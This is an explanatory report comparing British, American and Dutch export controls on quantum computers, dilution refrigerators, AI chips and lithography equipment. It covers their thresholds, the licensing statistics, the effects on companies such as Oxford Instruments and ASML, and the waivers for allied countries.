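The matching wording of the national controls is easier to explain than their numerical limits. The French embassy told *New Scientist* that the controls came out of "multilateral negotiations conducted over several years" in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The countries had probably agreed on a common text there and enacted it themselves when the group could not adopt it. France, Spain and the Netherlands acted before the UK, although PC Gamer describes other countries as following it. Germany joined them in July 2024. *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), published by the German research network DFN, also inferred from the identical wording that secret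 preliminary talks had taken place. It found no valid official justification for limits that cover machines too weak for practical use.

The rules only require a licence. Both news sites also overstated them by calling them a ban, and PC Gamer overstated their effect by predicting that universities would have to abandon plans to buy quantum computers.

The critics are right that 34 qubits is not many. To simulate 34 qubits exactly, an ordinary computer has to store 2³⁴ numbers of 16 bytes each, or about 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server. Even a perfect 34-qubit machine could not do a calculation beyond ordinary computers, so qubit count alone cannot justify the lowest step of the control. But that step covers machines with up to 99 qubits, and each extra qubit doubles the memory needed. Simulating 50 qubits would take about 18 petabytes.

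The lowest step makes more sense as a test of accuracy. No company was selling a machine with an error rate of 0.01% in 2024. A developer who could build 34 qubits that good would have solved much of the hardest engineering, and could try to link several such modules into a larger machine. The limits for larger machines may be related to error correction. The best-studied method starts to help when errors fall below roughly 1%, and every limit in the table is under that. The method needs many physical qubits for each logical one, which could explain why the drafters set higher error limits for larger machines. The top step is the hardest to defend, because a machine with 2,000 very poor qubits could not run a useful program.

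### The case for acting early

The best argument for early limits is that they could delay a hostile state's ability to read encrypted messages. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects much of the internet, and a hostile state can record messages now to read later. Slowing its progress by even a few years would keep some of those messages secret until they no longer matter. If a government waited for a useful machine before imposing limits, the designs and equipment would also have spread already.

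Early controls can also work by exploiting the small number of suppliers. Dongyoun Cho and Maria Shagina of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) call the approach "anticipatory containment", according to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026). They find that only a handful of companies make dilution refrigerators at industrial scale, led by Bluefors and the British firm Oxford Instruments.

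Others thought it was too soon for controls. The American think tank CNAS (2023) argued that US controls on quantum technology would probably do more harm than good at that stage, by slowing innovation and handicapping American companies. The German think tank MERICS (2024) pointed out that specific controls are harder to design while no approach to quantum computing is clearly ahead. The scale partly avoids this problem by measuring performance instead of naming a technology. The equipment list covers specific technologies, so if trapped atoms turn out to be the best approach, its controls on refrigerators will have targeted the wrong equipment.

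China has also begun to make its own equipment. The Quantum Insider reports that QuantumCTek and the Anhui Quantum Computing Engineering Research Centre started factory production of dilution refrigerators within two years of the first Western controls. Purified silicon is also available from Russia and China. The controls may still have delayed China somewhat, but Chinese laboratories now have a reason to buy domestic equipment even if Western governments ease them.

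### What companies lost, and what they feared

The clearest documented losses predate April 2024. Oxford Instruments removed £23 million of Chinese orders from its order book because of export licence controls, according to its *Announcement of preliminary results for the 12 months to 31 March 2024* (2024). That is about 7% of its order book a year earlier. The company also stopped selling quantum equipment in China and made a loss in its quantum business. Its financial year ended the day before the new entries took effect, so the entries cannot have caused these losses directly, although the company may have anticipated the change.

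In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, the trade secretary, Anne-Marie Trevelyan (2021), wrote that officials had already refused the company licences for China in 2020 over risks to national security or of diversion to weapons of mass destruction. She said the details were often too highly classified to share. She noted that the government had issued 947 licences for dual-use exports to China that year, so this was not a general embargo.

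At least one licence refusal seems to have moved a sale to a competitor. IISS analysts say that the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences reportedly bought refrigerators from Finland's Bluefors after Britain refused Oxford Instruments a licence. Finland had not yet fully introduced its own controls. The case is good evidence for coordinated rules, and it suggests that the earlier, uncoordinated refusals cost Britain sales for little benefit.

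Oxford Instruments has since sold the business. In the order *Acquisition of 100% of shareholding in Oxford Nanoscience Limited*, UK ministers allowed a subsidiary of the American company Quantum Design to buy it, on condition that the capability to make dilution refrigerators for government projects stays in the UK. The order does not connect the sale with export controls.

Customs officers at Heathrow stopped goods from Cryogenic, a London company that makes magnets and cooling systems, about eight times in a year, according to Made Here Now's *Top exporter fears being frozen out by Chinese weapon concerns* (2023). The company says that each time it either had a licence or the trade department had told it that it did not need one. Two of the shipments were going to a microscope maker in Japan. Managing director Jeremy Good said the business was "being strangled". The 2024 entries give firms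 like this a definite threshold to check, but they would not have prevented these stops, because officials acted on suspicions about how someone would use the goods rather than on a control entry.

The other drawbacks were predictions. The quantum industry's trade body had warned in 2023 that further controls could put off American companies thinking of moving to Britain, according to a *Telegraph* article that Slashdot quotes. In the same article, James Lindop of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland expected an "additional compliance burden" for developers and manufacturers. Photonics UK was more neutral in *UK export control updates impacting photonics*, telling members that the changes affected some photonic materials and laser-based 3D printing and advising them to check whether they needed a licence.

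When MPs questioned Quantinuum and the trade body UKQuantum in December 2025, much of the discussion was about money, skills and supply chains. Jonathan Legh-Smith of UKQuantum said that companies understood the need for caution with hostile states, but that "sometimes it would be useful to be told what you can and cannot do". He wanted British firms to get more help working with suppliers in allied countries. Jones described Britain's strength in cryogenics as a bargaining chip, though it can only be one while British companies remain competitive.

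Universities mostly responded with guidance. Edinburgh Research Office's *New export licensing requirement* summarised the affected items for staff and pointed them to the "light-touch" general licence. For academics, the main risk lies in emailing information rather than shipping equipment. The University of Cambridge's *Export Control Procedure* (2025) notes that most exports by its employees are intangible, such as research data, designs and source code. A physicist who sends an unpublished amplifier design to a collaborator in India may need a licence even if neither of them has a quantum computer, unless the work counts as basic scientific research.

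### Licence figures

The official statistics contain little information about these entries. The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its main licensing totals for all goods together. In 2025 the ECJU issued 10,414 standard individual export licences and refused 501. It told another 2,865 applicants that they did not need one, so many exporters were unsure what the lists cover or applied as a precaution.

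Cooley's *UK Government Unveils 2024 Export Control Trends* (2025) counts 600 refusals in 2024, the year the new entries began, against an average of 304 a year between 2008 and 2023. But the law firm links the refusals mainly to China and to controls on military end use, which apply to unlisted goods. Refusals that cited the national security of the UK or its allies rose only from 175 in 2023 to 180 in 2024, then fell to 113 in 2025. Any refusals caused by the quantum and chip entries do not stand out in these totals. The figures also exclude companies that gave up on a market without applying.

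Photonics UK told its members that the ECJU aimed to answer individual licence applications in under 20 days. The official target is to complete 70% within 20 working days and 99% within 60. On the new online system, which handled most applications in 2025, the unit completed 53% within 20 working days and 91% within 60. It blamed the move to that system and a growing number of complex cases, including "closer checks on exports of emerging and dual-use technologies".

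Registered users can filter licensing decisions by control entry, according to the UK Government's *Strategic export controls licensing data*, so more precise figures should be available. Those figures would still miss most trade with close allies, which can go under standing licences.

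## How the UK rules compare with the American and Dutch ones

The United States adopted matching controls on 6 September 2024, five months after the UK, in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses dual-use exports for the US Commerce Department, issued this as an interim final rule, so it applied to exporters before they could comment on it. The rule added 18 control entries, mainly for quantum computers, cryogenic equipment, electron microscopes, metal 3D printers and ceramic coatings. It also changed nine older entries, partly to cover etching tools and EUV masks. The new entries have numbers in the 900s, such as 4A906 for quantum computers, because the American list already used the 500s for firearms and spacecraft.

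The bureau explained its choices more fully than the British government had. It wrote that manufacturers already use metal printers to make parts for aircraft, missiles and propulsion systems, and that more precise printers could enable military capabilities that current printers cannot. It noted that ceramic composites are used in missile structures and hypersonic systems as well as jet engines. It did not explain why the quantum computer controls start at 34 qubits.

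### A worldwide requirement and its waiver

As in the UK, the licence requirement for these items applies to every destination. Under its published policy, the bureau presumes approval for Country Group A:1, which contains most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and denial for two groups that include China and Russia. It judges applications for all other countries case by case. The ECJU has no such presumptions for the British entries and assesses each application against general licensing criteria, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

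Many American exports to allies need no licence application because of a waiver called License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC). It applies if the destination has equivalent controls on the same item, and it also covers later transfers among the qualifying countries. Only the UK, Italy and Finland qualified for every eligible item in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), a table dated 17 September 2024 that was still current in November 2025. American companies could use the waiver to send controlled quantum computers to France and Japan, but they needed a licence to send the controlled refrigerators that cool them.

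The UK's OGEL instead uses the same list of countries for nearly all items, and a country can be on it without having matching controls. A British company can register and then send a refrigerator to South Korea, while an American company would need an individual licence, though it would probably get one. The American waiver requires no registration and gives other governments a reason to adopt the controls. But it depends on officials keeping the table up to date, and the Netherlands, which adopted matching controls in December 2024, was not in the table almost a year later.

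### AI chips

The September 2024 rule did not add an AI chip entry because the United States already had one, 3A090, which dates from 2022. A chip meets its main test in either of two ways:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a "performance density" of 5.92 or more.

Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7, so it meets the second test. Without that test, a maker could divide a powerful processor into several small chips, each under the main threshold, for the customer to link together. The UK has only one threshold, which is 6,000.

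NVIDIA's A100 and Graphcore's Bow, with TPPs of 4,992 and 5,600, therefore meet the American test but not the British one. The American entry exempts some chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 5090 gaming card has a TPP of about 6,700, so it is not exempt.

The American rules are less strict than the British ones in the destinations they cover. They require a licence for AI chips going to China, Russia and other countries of concern, or to companies with headquarters in some of those countries. A British exporter needs a licence, or registration for an OGEL, even to send an H100 to France. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the American requirement worldwide, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. According to Miller & Chevalier, a Washington law firm, the Bureau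 of Industry and Security planned to repeal the rule formally by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year.

The bureau also deleted 3A001.a.9, which covered "neural network integrated circuits" without defining the term, because 3A090 now served the same purpose. The UK has kept the entry.

### Sales to China

The United States has loosened its controls on AI chip sales to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, is within both limits. The conditions include testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a cap on sales to China relative to sales in the United States. Exporters still need a licence, and more powerful chips still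 face a presumption of denial. The US government has revised its chip rules repeatedly since 2022, so these terms may not have lasted to the end of 2026.

By contrast, policy on chipmaking tools has tightened. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report*, the bureau wrote that South Korean and Taiwanese companies with factories in China now need licences for equipment they could previously receive without one. It also reported granting only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List, its list of restricted foreign organisations, in the last three quarters of 2025. The report openly criticises the previous administration, but its licence counts are specific enough to be useful.

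The Trump administration seems more willing to let China buy finished chips than the tools to make them. The British government has announced no such distinction. Its decisions on finished chips also matter less, because American law already covers most of the advanced AI chips that a British dealer might resell.

### Reach beyond the border

American controls still apply to goods after they leave the United States, so a chip exported to Germany may need a second American licence to go on to China. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls can also apply to goods that have never been in the United States but were made with certain American technology, software or equipment. Global Sanctions, a legal information service, notes that the rule applies when the goods are supplied to particular high-risk countries or recipients.

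Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the American rule covers most of the world's AI chips. Sending a British-designed Bow chip from Bristol to Shanghai, for example, probably requires an American licence, although it doesn't require a British one under the UK's AI chip entry.

The UK has no equivalent rule. Once goods have left the country, the government relies mainly on licence conditions and undertakings from the buyer. British law also covers some deals that British citizens arrange between foreign countries, but mostly for weapons. This narrower reach avoids disputes over whose law applies, but it leaves the UK dependent on other governments.

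The two countries also treat foreign staff differently. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". For most of the technology covered by the September 2024 rule, this affects only people whose latest citizenship or permanent residence is in countries such as China and Russia.

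The US Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that requiring licences for foreign staff would be "devastating" to progress in quantum research, because more than half of American degrees in quantum fields go to temporary residents. It therefore issued a general licence for sharing quantum technology with foreign staff, on condition that employers report each year on who has access. The equivalent licence for gate-all-around transistors covers only people whom companies already employed on 6 September 2024. A Chinese engineer who joined an American chip company after that date may therefore need a licence to see a design that a longer-serving Chinese colleague can use freely.

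UK law does not treat disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national within the country as an export, except in some cases involving weapons of mass destruction. A Chinese engineer can work on a controlled quantum computer in Oxford without an export licence, although emailing the design to China would need one. The Academic Technology Approval Scheme does require many foreign researchers and postgraduate students to get government clearance before they work on sensitive subjects at a British university. Nationals of the EU, the United States and several other allies are exempt. The scheme is simpler for employers than the American system, but it does not cover most private companies, where much of the work on quantum computers is now done.

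### The Dutch rules and ASML

The Netherlands has far more influence over chipmaking than Britain because of ASML, which makes lithography machines. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, the most advanced type, and the leading maker of immersion scanners, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light and puts water between the lens and the wafer.

The first Dutch rules were Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), a regulation on advanced chipmaking equipment published in the official gazette. From 1 September 2023 it required a licence to export newer immersion scanners, two kinds of deposition tool, tools that grow silicon and silicon-germanium layers, and EUV pellicles. The government said it introduced the rules because advanced chips can be crucial to weapons, and did not name China.

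The Netherlands acted before the UK only on chipmaking tools, though commentators on the British rules have included it among the countries that moved first without making that distinction. The Dutch counterpart to the UK's 2024 list, Staatscourant's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024), uses the same scale for quantum computers and the same threshold for AI chips. It took effect on 1 December 2024, eight months after the British list.

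The Dutch government extended the chipmaking rules twice. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) added older immersion scanners to the rules from 7 September 2024. The government emphasised in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that this was not a ban, since officials would assess each company's application to export outside the EU.

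ASML called the change administrative and expected no effect on its revenue, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. The United States had already claimed control over these scanners when they contained American parts and were going to certain advanced factories. But the American rule does not apply if the exporting country controls the same machine. The Dutch extension therefore let ASML apply for licences from the Dutch government instead of the American one, which gave the Netherlands more say over its exports even though it was following American policy.

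The second extension, Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), took effect on 1 April 2025. It added:

- inspection tools that can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller;
- tools that measure how accurately the layers of a chip line up;
- more cleaning and deposition equipment;
- upgrades that let a controlled scanner process at least 1% more wafers per hour.

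The limit for inspection tools also covers older equipment. Van Gerven (2025) points out in *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* that the most advanced factories look for defects below 10 nanometres. The Dutch change followed a similar American one in December 2024.

Reuters' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment* attributes the original Dutch rules to American pressure to limit shipments to China. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the pressure continued in June 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that allies must not "undermine US export controls by backfilling". Kessler threatened unilateral action if countries including the Netherlands and Japan did not follow. The Dutch security argument may still be sincere, but American pressure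 did much to shape the timing and content of the rules.

The Dutch government was more open than the British one about the administrative burden of its controls. It expected the 2023 rules to lead to 24 licence applications at first and then 20 a year, and to cost businesses a one-off €188,000 to €334,000. For the older scanners, it expected nine applications at first and then five a year. These estimates exclude lost sales, which could cost far more. The Dutch government also involved the industry in preparing both extensions, while the British government held no formal consultation.

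### Why lithography needed a new rule

The Wassenaar list has long covered EUV machines because it includes any wafer scanner with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. Immersion scanners use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so they need a licence only if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less. The list estimates the smallest feature with this formula:

smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

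The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. Water raises the maximum from about 0.93 to 1.35. K represents how close the manufacturing process comes to the physical limit, and the Wassenaar list sets it at 0.35. For the best immersion scanner, the result is:

193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres

This is above 45, so the machine is outside the control. The Dutch rules set K at 0.25, the theoretical limit for a pattern of lines printed in one exposure:

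193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

The same machine now meets the threshold for control. A scanner that doesn't use water, with a numerical aperture of 0.93, still gives about 52 nanometres and does not meet it. With the new factor, the test therefore captures immersion scanners but not the simpler machines that many factories use for less advanced chips.

On its own, the new factor would have covered almost every high-end immersion scanner, including many that make ordinary chips. The Dutch therefore added a test based on overlay, which is how accurately a scanner lines up a new pattern with one already on the wafer. Manufacturers can make features smaller than a single exposure allows by splitting a pattern across several exposures, but only if these line up closely. The 2023 rule covered scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, so ASML's NXT:2000i, at 1.4 nanometres, needed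 a licence and the older NXT:1980Di, at 1.6, did not. The 2024 extension raised the limit to 2.4 nanometres, which covers both.

### What the UK added in December 2025

The UK's 2024 list had no new entries for lithography machines or deposition tools. For 20 months, a dealer could send a second-hand immersion scanner from Britain to China without a licence, unless its intended use triggered a separate control. The omission probably did little harm because Britain does not make these scanners, but it left the British rules behind the Dutch ones.

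The change came after the European Commission adopted Regulation 2025/2003 on 8 September 2025. The regulation added much of what EU members had controlled separately to the common EU list from 15 November. The Dutch government then repealed its December 2024 regulation and removed the duplicated items from its chipmaking rules, as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) sets out. The government kept national controls on the older scanners, the inspection and measuring tools, the cleaning equipment, the throughput upgrades and some deposition tools.

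The UK adopted the matching entries a month later, so some of its current rules have Dutch origins. In the UK Government's December 2025 list, the scanner entry, 3B501.f, uses the same K of 0.25 and the original Dutch overlay limit of 1.5 nanometres. The entry for deposition tools, 3B501.n, includes a Dutch control on machines that insulate gaps less than 25 nanometres wide between metal lines. Much of the rest of 3B501.n, such as the controls on cobalt plating, closely resembles older American text.

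Part of the scanner entry seems to have no effect. This part covers machines with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, but only if they are outside the older Wassenaar entry, which already includes all of them. The first Dutch regulation had the same redundant clause.

The December additions also included 3A502.i, which covers equipment containing large reprogrammable chips. Exporters add up the inputs to the chips' "lookup tables", the small blocks that a user configures to perform logic. The limit is 1.8 million inputs, which two chips reach if each has 150,000 six-input tables.

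3B501's control on specially designed components may matter more to British companies than the scanner control itself. A company that makes a custom part for ASML's newer immersion scanners now needs a licence to send it to the Netherlands, although it can normally use an OGEL. The UK did not copy the rest of the Dutch national controls. For example, exporting an NXT:1980Di from the Netherlands to China requires a licence under the Dutch list, but the British list still did not cover that machine.

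### The three systems compared

The British and Dutch columns use the lists in force at the end of 2025, so they leave out the British amendments of 1 December 2026.

| | UK | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | Eight-step scale starting at 34 qubits | Same scale | Same scale, through the EU list |
| AI chips | TPP of 6,000 | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | TPP of 6,000, through the EU list |
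| Immersion scanners | Overlay of 1.5 nm or less | Overlay of 2.4 nm or less, with narrower rules above 1.5 nm | Overlay of 2.4 nm or less |
| Advanced wafer inspection tools | No equivalent entry | Controlled since December 2024 | Controlled if they find defects of 21 nm or less |
| Where a licence is needed | All destinations | All destinations for the September 2024 items; selected countries and companies for AI chips and many chipmaking tools | All destinations outside the EU |
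| Main waiver for allies | OGEL, after registration | License Exception IEC, for countries with matching controls | EU general authorisation for nine countries, including the UK and US; excludes items only on the Dutch list |
| Reach abroad | Mostly ends at export, apart from licence conditions | Covers re-exports and some foreign-made goods | Mostly ends at export, apart from licence conditions |
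| Disclosure to foreign staff at home | Generally no export licence | May need a licence | Generally no export licence |
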